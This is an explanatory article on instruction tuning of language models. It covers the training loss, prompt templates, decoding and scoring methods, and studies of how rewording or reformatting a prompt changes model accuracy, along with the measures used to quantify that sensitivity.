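# Instruction tuning: sensitivity to wording, and whether many examples or a few good ones work better

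## How instruction tuning works

Instruction tuning trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to do what a request asks. Developers take a model that has learned only to continue text and train it further on pairs of instructions and desired answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used the term for training on existing research datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. The term now covers any training on instructions and answers, and many practitioners call it supervised fine-tuning.

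### From continuing a text to answering a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers create a base model through pretraining, in which they run a vast body of raw text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the actual next token more probable.

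To a base model a question is just more text, and on a web page the likeliest thing to follow a question may be another question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and carries on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. He also prints a real case. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplied George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned descendant of that model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped. (Tülu 3 had gone through later training stages as well, so instruction tuning cannot take all the credit.)

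In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed language models' failures to follow instructions to their training objective, which is to predict the next token of a web page rather than to do what a user asks. Making the model larger was not enough to fix this, since human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations and feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

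### One training step

A training example often starts as a record in a dataset, such as the text of a film review and a label that marks it as positive or negative. A template turns the record into something a person might type. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022), a tool for writing and sharing templates, treats a template as a function that inserts a record's fields into slots in a fixed wording and returns an input text and a target text.

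A chat template surrounds the filled template and shows the model where the request ends and where the answer should begin. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reproduces the chat template used with Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-written examples. It consists of a heading for the instruction, the instruction, a heading for the response, and the response. Most chat models use reserved tokens instead of headings. An end marker closes the answer, and the model learns to stop by learning to produce this marker like any other token.

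The training program then runs the whole sequence through the model. At each position in the answer, the model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens, given the prompt and the correct earlier tokens of the answer rather than tokens it generated itself. The program then calculates a penalty called the cross-entropy. Because each position has only one correct token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

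Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss as follows, with the letters slightly changed here:

$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_M\!\left(y_i^{(j)}\mid x_i,\,y_i^{(1)},\dots,y_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i|}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $N$ is the number of training examples, and $i$ picks out one of them.
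- $x_i$ is the prompt of example $i$: the instruction together with any input, such as the review.
- $y_i$ is the desired answer, $|y_i|$ its length in tokens, and $y_i^{(j)}$ its $j$-th token.
- $p_M$ is the probability that the model $M$ gives to that token, given everything to the right of the bar.

The loss is the average penalty per answer token, where each penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the answer is the token "positive" followed by the end marker, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The penalties are 0.51 and 0.11, and the loss is their mean, 0.31. An optimiser calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, shifts them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch of examples.

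The prompt appears in the formula only to the right of the bar, so the model reads it but incurs no penalty for failing to predict it. This is called prompt masking. In the classification experiments of *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, each example therefore supplies only about two tokens of training signal, the label and the end marker. Since the formula averages over tokens, a 500-token essay would count 250 times as much as one of these two-token answers, so the number of examples in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it.

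Masking the prompt remains the usual practice, but there is some evidence against it. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, giving prompt tokens and answer tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. The standard choice of 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer never gave the best average score in any of the 15 model and dataset pairings, and the best weights scored 6.55 percent higher on average, in relative terms. That average probably overstates the benefit, because it compares the standard setting with the best of 35, chosen using the same benchmark scores. In more than half of the pairings, the gain was under 3 percent.

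### One review, two templates

A dataset page at Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets, contains a one-line film review with the label "positive": "this gender-bending comedy is generally quite funny". Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, published a long list of templates for film reviews. Two of them turn this review into the following prompts:

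- The following movie review expresses what sentiment? This gender-bending comedy is generally quite funny.
- This gender-bending comedy is generally quite funny. What sentiment does the writer express for the movie?

The right answer to both prompts is "positive". The prompts are paraphrases, which means they ask for the same thing in different words. They also differ in order, with the instruction first in one and last in the other. A person would answer both the same way. If a model generates its answers without randomness and answers "positive" to one prompt and "negative" to the other, the wording must have caused the difference.

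Other templates in the list change the expected answer or the task itself. "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?" requires the same judgement, but the answer for a positive review is "Yes", so anyone comparing the two templates must first convert their answers to common labels. Another template ends with "This is definitely not a" for the model to complete, so the correct next word for a positive review is "negative". Some templates reverse the task by asking the model to write a review with a given sentiment. Wei and colleagues included up to three of these per dataset for variety. They are useful in training, but they are new tasks rather than paraphrases of the original one.

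### Tasks, examples and wordings

The numbers of tasks, examples and wordings in training data can grow independently, but descriptions of the data often conflate them. A task is a kind of work, such as judging the sentiment of a review or translating a sentence. An example is one instance of a task, such as a particular review paired with its answer. A wording is one way of phrasing the instruction, in practice usually one template.

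A thousand reviews under one template give one task, a thousand examples and one wording. Using ten templates for every review produces ten thousand training pairs without adding a review or a task. Collections differ in how many templates they use for each example. For their model FLAN, Wei and colleagues gathered 62 datasets in twelve groups of tasks and wrote ten templates for each dataset. They took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and used one randomly chosen template for each example. For their model T0, Sanh and colleagues used many templates for each example, drawn from a public pool that then held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, or about twelve per dataset.

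Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Sanh and colleagues count 2,073 "prompts", by which they mean templates, while the roughly 13,000 training "prompts" that Ouyang and colleagues report are individual requests, each with an answer written by a person. "Task" has no fixed definition either. Sanh and colleagues grouped 62 datasets into twelve tasks, mainly by format, and they mention an earlier collection with 61 narrowly defined tasks in only nine datasets. One collection may therefore have five times as many tasks as another only because its tasks are defined more narrowly.

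In a small curated set, the numbers of examples, wordings and tasks tend to rise together. LIMA, a set of about a thousand examples, draws on question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and hand-written requests. It uses no templates, so nearly every example has its own wording, and often its own task. A thousand reviews under one template would provide as many examples, but only one instruction wording and one task.

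### How a model's probabilities become an answer

A trained model still outputs only probabilities, so a decoding method has to choose the tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it picks the end marker. The same prompt then gives the same answer each time, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which are usually adjusted by a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

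The choice between sampling and greedy decoding affects studies of rewording. Under sampling, a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a difference between two paraphrases is weak evidence unless researchers run each one several times. Greedy decoding removes that noise but can make a small shift look large. If a new wording lowers the probability of "positive" from 51 percent to 49 percent, and "negative" has the remaining probability, the answer flips. Lambert reports that in the open Olmo 3 project, most evaluations of this kind varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the team held the set-up constant. He adds that models that write out long reasoning before answering almost always do best with some randomness, so greedy decoding is not always a fair test of them.

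### Three ways of scoring an answer

Likelihood scoring evaluates a model without having it generate text. The evaluator lists the permitted answers, computes the probability the model assigns to each as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Sanh and colleagues call this rank classification. It takes little compute, involves no random sampling, and works on base models that cannot yet keep to a format. However, it can credit a model with answers it might never generate. If "positive" has a probability of 4 percent and "negative" 1 percent, the method records "positive", even though the model would most likely have begun some other way if it were generating freely.

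The scoring method can change the result. An evaluator may score the letter of an option or its full text. If it scores the full text without correcting for length, longer options are at a disadvantage because each additional token can only lower the total probability. Wei and colleagues note that when there are many ways of saying "yes", the probability is split among them, so the one on the list can score lower than "no". They addressed this by printing the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

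Matching against a reference text scores what the model writes. The strictest form, exact match, requires the output to equal the stored answer. Looser forms search the output for the answer or for a fixed phrase that introduces it. For translations and summaries, evaluators often count the word sequences that the output shares with a reference. A model that writes "I'd call this one favourable" has judged the review correctly but scores zero because its answer is in the wrong format. Lambert warns that scores can drop sharply when the test expects a format that the model does not produce. Exact match is still the standard method for tuned models.

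Open-ended requests have no single right answer, so researchers use a model judge, a second language model that grades the output or compares it with another. Chatterjee and colleagues used both kinds. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini decided for each of 805 prompts whether their model or an older OpenAI model had answered better. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.3-70B rated 160 responses from 1 to 10. A judge can recognise a good answer in any form, but it is also a language model with its own prompt, so it may share the sensitivity to wording that it is used to help measure.

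### The two disputed questions

Developers usually train a model further after instruction tuning and before deploying it. They use either preference learning, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better, or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the score each one receives. Findings about models that have only had instruction tuning therefore may not apply to the assistants people use.

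Researchers disagree about why a tuned model changes its answer when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. They also disagree about whether good behaviour requires millions of varied examples, in the tradition of FLAN and T0, or only about a thousand carefully chosen ones, as in LIMA.

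## What happens when an instruction is reworded or reformatted

Rewording an instruction nearly always changes a tuned model's score, by anywhere from a fraction of a point to most of the scale. The size of the change depends on the model, whether the researchers changed the words or the layout, whether the prompt contains worked examples, and whether they report an average or a worst case. The best-known figures date from 2022 to 2024 and come from models that are now several generations old. Newer models have the same weakness, though it is milder in the best of them.

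### Familiar and unfamiliar wordings

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked whether a tuned model does worse with an instruction that did not appear in its training data. They needed to know the training instructions, so they chose models with public tuning data: Flan-T5, which is Google's T5 model tuned on an enlarged version of the FLAN data; T0++, a variant of T0; and the Alpaca models, which are Meta's Llama models tuned on the Alpaca set.

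Sun and colleagues found the familiar wordings by searching the training collections by hand for instructions that suited multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions, or sorting a text into one of several categories. For the unfamiliar wordings, they recruited 36 graduate students in language processing who all had some experience with tuned models. The students wrote 319 new instructions that they would actually use for the tasks.

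The tests came from two benchmarks. MMLU has 57 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects that need expert knowledge. BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks from many contributors, and Sun and colleagues used 14 tasks from its smaller "Lite" version. They tried 20 new instructions on MMLU and 10 on each BIG-bench task. They used likelihood scoring, so a model could not lose marks for formatting errors.

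In one example, the model had to choose whether liquids in a desert will be "rainbow", "plentiful", "meager" or "talented". It chose "meager" when given a familiar instruction to pick the correct option, but "rainbow" when given a new instruction that described the question as needing expert knowledge and careful examination.

The average accuracy of each model, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Familiar wordings | New wordings | Drop in points | Largest drop in any task group |
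|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 5.5 (yes or no) |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 (question answering) |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 15.7 (several categories) |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 14.0 (several categories) |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | 11.4 (yes or no) |

The paper's running text reports bigger losses than this table. It gives a loss of 6.9 points for Flan-T5-XXL (the 11-billion-parameter model) and an average of "over five points" across models. The table gives 2.2 for that model and an average of 3.8 across all five. The version submitted for review at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), has the same mismatch. The abstract for Sun and colleagues' conference presentation gives no figure. The table deserves more trust because each overall score is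 the plain average of four groups of tasks (MMLU and three types of BIG-bench task), and Flan-T5-11B lost at most 3.4 points in any group, so no weighting of the groups could produce 6.9.

Performance dropped in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task group, but three combinations account for more than half of the total loss: the two Alpaca models on sorting into several categories, and T0++ on yes-or-no questions. On MMLU, no model lost more than 2.2 points, and T0++ gained slightly. The ICLR version adds a significance test across datasets, in which the overall drop is significant for every model except T0++.

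Scores also varied much more across the new wordings. On the BIG-bench question-answering tasks, Flan-T5-11B's scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across familiar wordings and 8.5 across new ones, while the average fell only from 67.9 to 64.6. A good new wording can therefore easily beat a typical familiar one. For someone who writes a single prompt, an unlucky choice of words is a bigger risk than the average drop in score.

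The instructions differed in more than novelty. Sun and colleagues used the same general instructions for all tasks of one type, while the students wrote theirs for a particular BIG-bench task. A tailored instruction ought to help, so the drop is more surprising. But length and level of detail probably changed along with familiarity, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Free-form answers also got worse, though the drop varied by task. The ICLR version reports that new wordings cut Flan-T5-3B's score on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 41.5 to 32.3. This score counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. The same model lost only 0.4 points on XSum, another set of news summaries, and 0.7 on translation from French to German.

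### A wrong instruction that the model has seen

Sun and colleagues then tested Flan-T5-11B on seven BIG-bench datasets, comparing correct but new instructions with wrong ones copied from the training data. For a task that involved naming the language of a sentence, the correct instruction was to select the language from the choices, and the wrong one was to find the category to which four words belong. Averaged over the datasets, the model was more accurate with the wrong but familiar instructions.

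This suggests that the model relied heavily on recognising instructions from its training. However, Sun and colleagues took the wrong instructions from tasks with the same output format, and the scoring considered only the permitted answers. A sentence and a list of languages largely reveal the task, so the model may have needed only a familiar cue to choose from a list. Sun and colleagues also cite Webson and Pavlick (2022), who found that irrelevant or misleading prompts often left performance unchanged.

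If recognition matters, then new instructions that resemble familiar ones should do less harm. Sun and colleagues tested this using the model's internal representation of a prompt, which is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes from the text. They took it from the second-to-last layer at the moment the model begins its answer, and measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest familiar one. For Flan-T5-11B, the results by task group were:

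| Task group | Average distance | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| BIG-bench, yes or no | 25.3 | 2.0 |
| BIG-bench, several categories | 26.1 | 2.8 |
| BIG-bench, question answering | 37.9 | 3.4 |

The drop grows with the distance in all four rows, but four averages are little evidence. When Sun and colleagues fitted a line to the more detailed data, the relationship was weak, with a p-value of 0.08. If distance had no bearing on accuracy, a slope at least this steep would still turn up about eight times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five. The link is plausible but unproven, though Sun and colleagues used it as the basis for a remedy that trains a model to treat paraphrases alike.

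They repeated the comparison on Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the range they could test, and the gap between familiar and new wordings did not shrink as size increased. They left open whether models with 175 billion parameters or more would do better. In the ICLR version, they also compared Alpaca tuning on Llama and its successor, Llama 2, and found no marked gain in robustness from the better base model.

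### What worked examples change

In their main tests, Sun and colleagues gave the model an instruction and an input, but no solved examples. Many prompts also include solved examples, called demonstrations. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* that demonstrations make the wording of the instruction matter far less.

They tuned T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks in which a short paragraph defines each task. They then damaged the definitions of 154 held-out tasks, for instance by deleting words, shuffling them, or swapping in the definition of a different task. Six of their twelve categories of task use exact match. Averaged over those six on the English tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model scored as follows, in percent:

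| Change to the definition | No demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 52.6 |
| Sentences in random order | 38.2 | 51.7 |
| Common words such as "the" removed | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| All words in random order | 12.2 | 49.1 |

Scrambling the words of the instruction lowered the model's score by more than two thirds when the prompt had no demonstrations, and by 3.5 points when it had two. With two correct demonstrations, the model averaged 40.1 even when given the definition of a different task, about the same as with the right definition and no demonstrations.

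A wrong definition without demonstrations lowered performance sharply, from 49.8 to 2.4 on judging whether a question is answerable. Sun and colleagues found seemingly the opposite with wrong instructions, but they kept the output format and compared only permitted answers, so a model with the wrong instruction still had a good chance of scoring. Gu and colleagues picked a definition at random, which could require a completely different kind of output, and exact match gives no credit for that.

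To test paraphrases as well as scrambled text, Gu and colleagues also had three graduate students rewrite the definitions of 23 tasks. Two checkers had to agree that each new version was valid and different enough from the original. With demonstrations in the prompt, the 11-billion-parameter model's average score on the new definitions was within two points of its score on the original in eleven of the twelve categories. In the other category, working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to, its score fell from 62.0 to 56.7. The smaller model's scores changed more in a few categories, and in one of them it scored higher on the rewritten definitions than on the original.

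Short prompts without demonstrations were much harder. Gu and colleagues tested the same models on DiversePrompt, a set of 24 tasks, each with several prompts that average about eleven words. Most scores were poor, and many varied widely. On one cause-and-effect task, the smaller model averaged 50.5, with a standard deviation of 15.1 across prompts. Many of the tasks were also unlike those in training, so the short wording alone cannot explain the poor results.

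Sun and colleagues saw a much smaller benefit from demonstrations. In the ICLR version, they report that demonstrations slightly reduced the performance gap between familiar and new wordings on average, but that the result depended heavily on which examples went into the prompt. The findings probably differ because demonstrations can restore information that scrambling destroys, whereas the students' new instructions were already correct and left less to restore.

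### Changing only the layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much a prompt's appearance matters when its words stay the same.

FormatSpread starts from a grammar, a set of rules that generates many layouts for the same prompt. Take a prompt with a field for a film review and a field for the answer. The rules can vary:

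- the casing of the labels ("Review" or "REVIEW");
- the separator between a label and its text (a colon, a dash or a line break);
- the spacing and punctuation between one field and the next;
- the way in which a multiple-choice prompt numbers its options.

None of these choices changes the task, but together they produce many layouts. Three casings, five separators and four ways of joining the fields give 60, and running every layout on every test example would take a lot of compute. FormatSpread therefore sets a fixed limit on the number of model runs. It tests layouts on small batches of examples and keeps a running estimate of each layout's accuracy, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It then uses most of the remaining runs on layouts that could still turn out to be the best, and does the same for the worst. This gives an estimate of the spread, which is the gap in accuracy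 between the best and worst layouts.

The largest spread that Sclar and colleagues found was 76 accuracy points, with Llama-2-13B. A layout change that most readers would consider trivial could therefore separate a good score from a near-total failure. Because the study searched for extremes, this figure shows what can happen on an unlucky task but is little evidence of what happens on a typical one. Llama-2-13B is also a base model, so its behaviour should not be attributed to instruction tuning.

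Sclar and colleagues report, however, that sensitivity to layout persisted after instruction tuning, in larger models, and with more demonstrations. Gu and colleagues found that demonstrations helped their models cope with a damaged or reworded definition, but that benefit may not extend to layout, since the 76-point gap occurred in prompts that already had demonstrations.

The order of answer options should not matter either. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, cites a test by Guan and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 lost about 2.8 percent of its accuracy when the options were reordered. That loss is small compared with 76 points, but GPT-4 is a far stronger model, and Guan and colleagues did not search for the worst order.

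### How newer models do

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The best models now score above 95 percent on it, and Dong and colleagues wanted to know whether these models would do as well on close variants of the same prompts, which they call cousin prompts.

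The extended benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine cousin prompts to each original. Only three are strict paraphrases. For example, a request for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words becomes a request for a blog-style article of the same length. Three others add a requirement that does not conflict with the original, and the last three change a requirement or the task itself, for example by asking for around 450 words.

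The score is strict. For a group of $k$ related prompts with answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$, it is

$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbb{I}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{passed}(y_j)=k\right)$$

Here $\text{passed}(y_j)$ is 1 if an answer meets the requirements and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes every prompt in it, so failing one prompt in ten counts the same as failing all ten. The benchmark score is the percentage of the 541 groups for which the model gets credit.

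The results for the strongest model and two weak ones, in percent, were:

| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 78.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 22.2 |

Dong and colleagues state in their abstract that performance can drop by up to 61.8 percent, and they kept that abstract when the paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. The figure is the relative fall for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from the first column to the last. It overstates the effect of rewording because it includes prompts that ask for something different.

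The middle column isolates the effect of paraphrase. GPT-5's score falls by 5.5 points there, or about 30 prompts out of 541. It passed these prompts in the original wording but failed at least one of three rewordings. GPT-3.5's score falls by 13.2 points, or about 71 prompts. GPT-3.5 therefore failed on about a fifth of the prompts it had originally passed, and GPT-5 on about one in seventeen. This is progress, but it is still a surprising number of failures for a model with a nearly perfect score on the original benchmark.

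These figures are not comparable with the drops that Sun and colleagues measured. Reliable@k can only stay level or fall as prompts are added, even if the average pass rate does not change, whereas an average over new wordings can go up or down. If GPT-5 had a 95.9 percent chance of passing any wording and its failures were independent, it would pass all four wordings 84.6 percent of the time. If it were perfectly consistent, it would pass all four 95.9 percent of the time. The actual figure of 90.4 percent is about halfway between, so some requests are hard for GPT-5 however they are worded, while its success on others depends on the wording.

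A model could also fail because the paraphrase itself was faulty. Dong and colleagues used language models to write and check the cousin prompts, and gave the checker the code that scores the answers. When they planted errors in 900 prompts, the checker caught 898. Faulty prompts are therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop, although subtle shifts in meaning may be harder to spot than deliberate errors.

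The basic older finding still holds, since rewording causes failures even in models far stronger than Flan-T5. The finding that size does not help now looks less general, since the weakest models did worst and GPT-5 did best. Accuracy alone is still a poor guide to how consistently a model handles rewording. Among the 26 open models, Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th on the original prompts and 7th on all ten.

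The comparison of familiar and unfamiliar wordings is much harder to repeat because it needs the training instructions, which companies rarely publish. Sun and colleagues left out Llama 2 Chat for this reason. The same problem rules out GPT-5, since nobody outside OpenAI can tell which IFEval++ rephrasings resemble its training data. IFEval++ also doesn't update the 76-point figure for layout, because it varies wording and requirements rather than casing and separators.

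There is also much less evidence on behaviour with no simple right answer, such as honesty or flattery, where random sampling and model judges make the effect of rewording harder to isolate.

### When the answer loses its format

Sometimes a reworded request gets the right answer in the wrong form. In a medical example from Alkaeed, the prompt describes a patient with signs of chronic lung disease and asks for the diagnosis in JSON, a structured format that software can read, with the labels "answer" and "explanation". After a change in the prompt's vocabulary, the model still gave the right diagnosis, but under the label "My answer is". A doctor could still understand the response, but a program that looks for "answer" would find nothing. After a change in sentence structure, the model got both the diagnosis and the labels wrong.

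*Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (May 2026) examines a distinct problem, in which rewording a prompt makes models drop the answer format it specifies.

Alkaeed's overall results are milder than the abstract's warning that models "often break down" when the sentence structure changes. GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell from 99.2 percent to 96.1 percent with reworded vocabulary and to 94.2 percent with altered structure. The other four models declined similarly. Each condition used 100 questions, so a five-point drop is about five questions.

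Some of the rewordings were also faulty. One automatic substitution replaced "auscultation", listening to the sounds of the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. A model that changes its answer after such a swap may be responding to a different question. The study dates from 2026 but tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised medical models, so it is not evidence about current systems.

In an earlier clinical study, *Open (Clinical) LLMs Are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) used more natural wordings, collected from medical doctors, to test seven models, some general and some specialised. Performance varied substantially in all seven, and the models with extra training on clinical data were especially brittle. This matters because hospitals might well choose those models for their specialist knowledge. Alkaeed's figures neither confirm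 nor refute the finding about clinical models, since the medical model BioLlama3 lost 5.8 points of valid responses and the general Llama 3 lost 4.6, a difference of about one question.

Ceballos-Arroyo and colleagues also looked at predictions of which patients would die. Different but equally valid instructions changed both the overall accuracy and the gaps in performance between demographic groups. A hospital that checks a model for fairness with one wording could therefore miss a gap that appears when a doctor phrases the request differently.

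## How sensitivity to wording is measured

Studies of rewording report such different effects partly because they measure different things. Some compare a model's overall test scores under different wordings. Others compare its answers to each question, and a few check only whether the output changes, regardless of correctness. The same model can look steady on one measure and very unsteady on another.

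### Comparing scores on a whole test

Suppose researchers give a model a test of $m$ questions in $k$ wordings. Let $s_{j,l}$ be the score for question $j$ in wording $l$, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one. The model's score on the whole test in wording $l$ is the average

$$A_l=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{j,l}$$

Researchers usually summarise the resulting $k$ scores by their mean, the best, the worst and the spread:

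$$\text{spread}=\max_l A_l-\min_l A_l$$

The mean is the score to expect from a wording picked at random, but it doesn't show how much scores vary between wordings. The spread, which is the gap between the best and worst scores, does show this. However, it also depends on how many wordings the researchers try, since an extra wording can widen the gap but never narrow it. A spread over 200 wordings is therefore not comparable with a spread over ten. The standard deviation does not grow in this way, though it can hide one very bad wording among many good ones.

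Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the standard instruction and a person removed the faulty paraphrases, which left roughly 175 to 240 wordings per task. The other 14 were the BIG-bench tasks used by Sun and colleagues, with the same 7 to 12 hand-written instructions per task. The main study tested 16 openly available tuned models, and a smaller one tested four OpenAI models.

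Their main concern was whether a benchmark with a single instruction ranks models reliably. To test this, they treated each wording as a judge that ranks the models, and computed Kendall's $W$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. With $n$ models and $k$ wordings, it is

$$W=\frac{12\,D}{k^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the models' total ranks are, where a model's total is the sum of its ranks over all wordings. $D$ is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the mean total. If every wording ranks the models identically, $W$ is 1. If the rankings have nothing in common, the totals are nearly equal and $W$ is close to 0.

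$W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54 on 10 simple language exercises from the LMENTRY benchmark, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench. Ranking models by their scores on a single instruction is therefore unreliable for the LMENTRY tasks but passable for most of the BIG-bench tasks. $W$ also falls when models are about equally good, because small changes in score can then reorder them.

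In one of the more dramatic cases that Mizrahi and colleagues report, the model T0pp came first on a BIG-bench task with one instruction and ninth with another. They chose that pair of instructions, from the more than 15,000 pairs that 175 wordings make, because it produced the least agreement. The case shows what an unlucky choice can do, but $W$ is better evidence of what usually happens because it takes every wording into account.

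### Different scores for different users

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary score depends on who needs it. A company building a product around one fixed prompt can search for the wording that suits its model, so it should compare models by their best score (MaxP). (It should then confirm the winning wording on new questions, because the best of 200 scores is partly luck.) Developers who publish a general model cannot control how people will phrase things, so they should report the mean score (AvgP).

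MaxP and AvgP can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest MaxP of all the models, 0.74, but their AvgP was only 0.17 and 0.15.

For products in which users write their own prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues combine the two into one score:

$$\text{Sat}=1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP}),\qquad \text{CPS}=\text{Sat}\times\text{MaxP}$$

Sat, short for saturation, is high when a typical wording does nearly as well as the best one. CPS, the combined performance score, is high when a model does well with its best wording and also has a high Sat. Falcon has a Sat of 0.43 on the rhyming task, which reduces its CPS to 0.32.

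At the same average score, though, a model whose scores vary with wording can match or beat a perfectly steady one on CPS. A model that scores 0.5 with every wording has a CPS of 0.5. A model that averages 0.5 but reaches 1.0 with its best wording has a Sat of 0.5 and also a CPS of 0.5, and one that averages 0.5 with a best score of 0.75 has a CPS of 0.56. To judge steadiness, it is better to look at MaxP and AvgP separately.

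Testing hundreds of wordings also takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents PromptEval, which estimates the distribution of scores over many wordings from a small fraction of the runs. A full evaluation with 200 wordings and 1,000 questions would take 200,000 runs. PromptEval would need about 2,000 to 4,000, as many as it takes to test two to four wordings in full.

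PromptEval's estimates include quantiles, such as the score that 95 percent of wordings exceed. A low quantile is often more useful than the worst score, because it does not keep falling as researchers add wordings. FormatSpread instead uses its runs to find the highest and lowest scores. PromptEval's estimates describe only the wordings in the pool, and the paper leaves open how to choose them.

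### Changes that cancel out

All the measures so far start from scores on a whole test, and this can hide a great deal. Suppose a model answers four questions in three wordings, with these results:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Wording B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Wording C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

The mean, best and worst scores are all 75 percent, and the spread is zero. These figures don't show that the model's success on three of the four questions depends on the wording. The model gets one question wrong in each wording, but a different one each time, so the totals are the same. For example, someone who asks question 1 in wording C gets a wrong answer that either of the other wordings would have avoided.

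Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measures how much of a model's sensitivity disappears in this way. Sadrieh defines two spans for each dataset. The global span is the ordinary spread, and the local span takes the best and worst wording for each question separately before averaging:

$$\text{span}^{\text{glob}}=\max_l\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}s_{j,l}-\min_l\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}s_{j,l}$$

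$$\text{span}^{\text{loc}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\left(\max_l s_{j,l}-\min_l s_{j,l}\right)$$

The global span can never exceed the local one, because a single wording cannot do better on the whole test than a free choice of wording for every question. The interaction fraction is the share of the local span that the global span fails to capture:

$$\rho^{\text{int}}=1-\frac{\text{span}^{\text{glob}}}{\text{span}^{\text{loc}}}$$

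In the example, questions 1 to 3 each have a gap of 1 between their best and worst wording, and question 4 has a gap of 0. The local span is therefore 0.75 and the global span is 0. The interaction fraction is 1, so the best and worst wordings depend entirely on the question.

Suppose instead that the three wordings had scored 1110, 1100 and 1000. The results on two of the four questions would change with the wording, so the local span would be 0.5. The global span would also be 0.5, since the scores run from 75 percent down to 25 percent. The interaction fraction would be 0, because the first wording is never worse than the others on any question, and switching to it would fix the problem.

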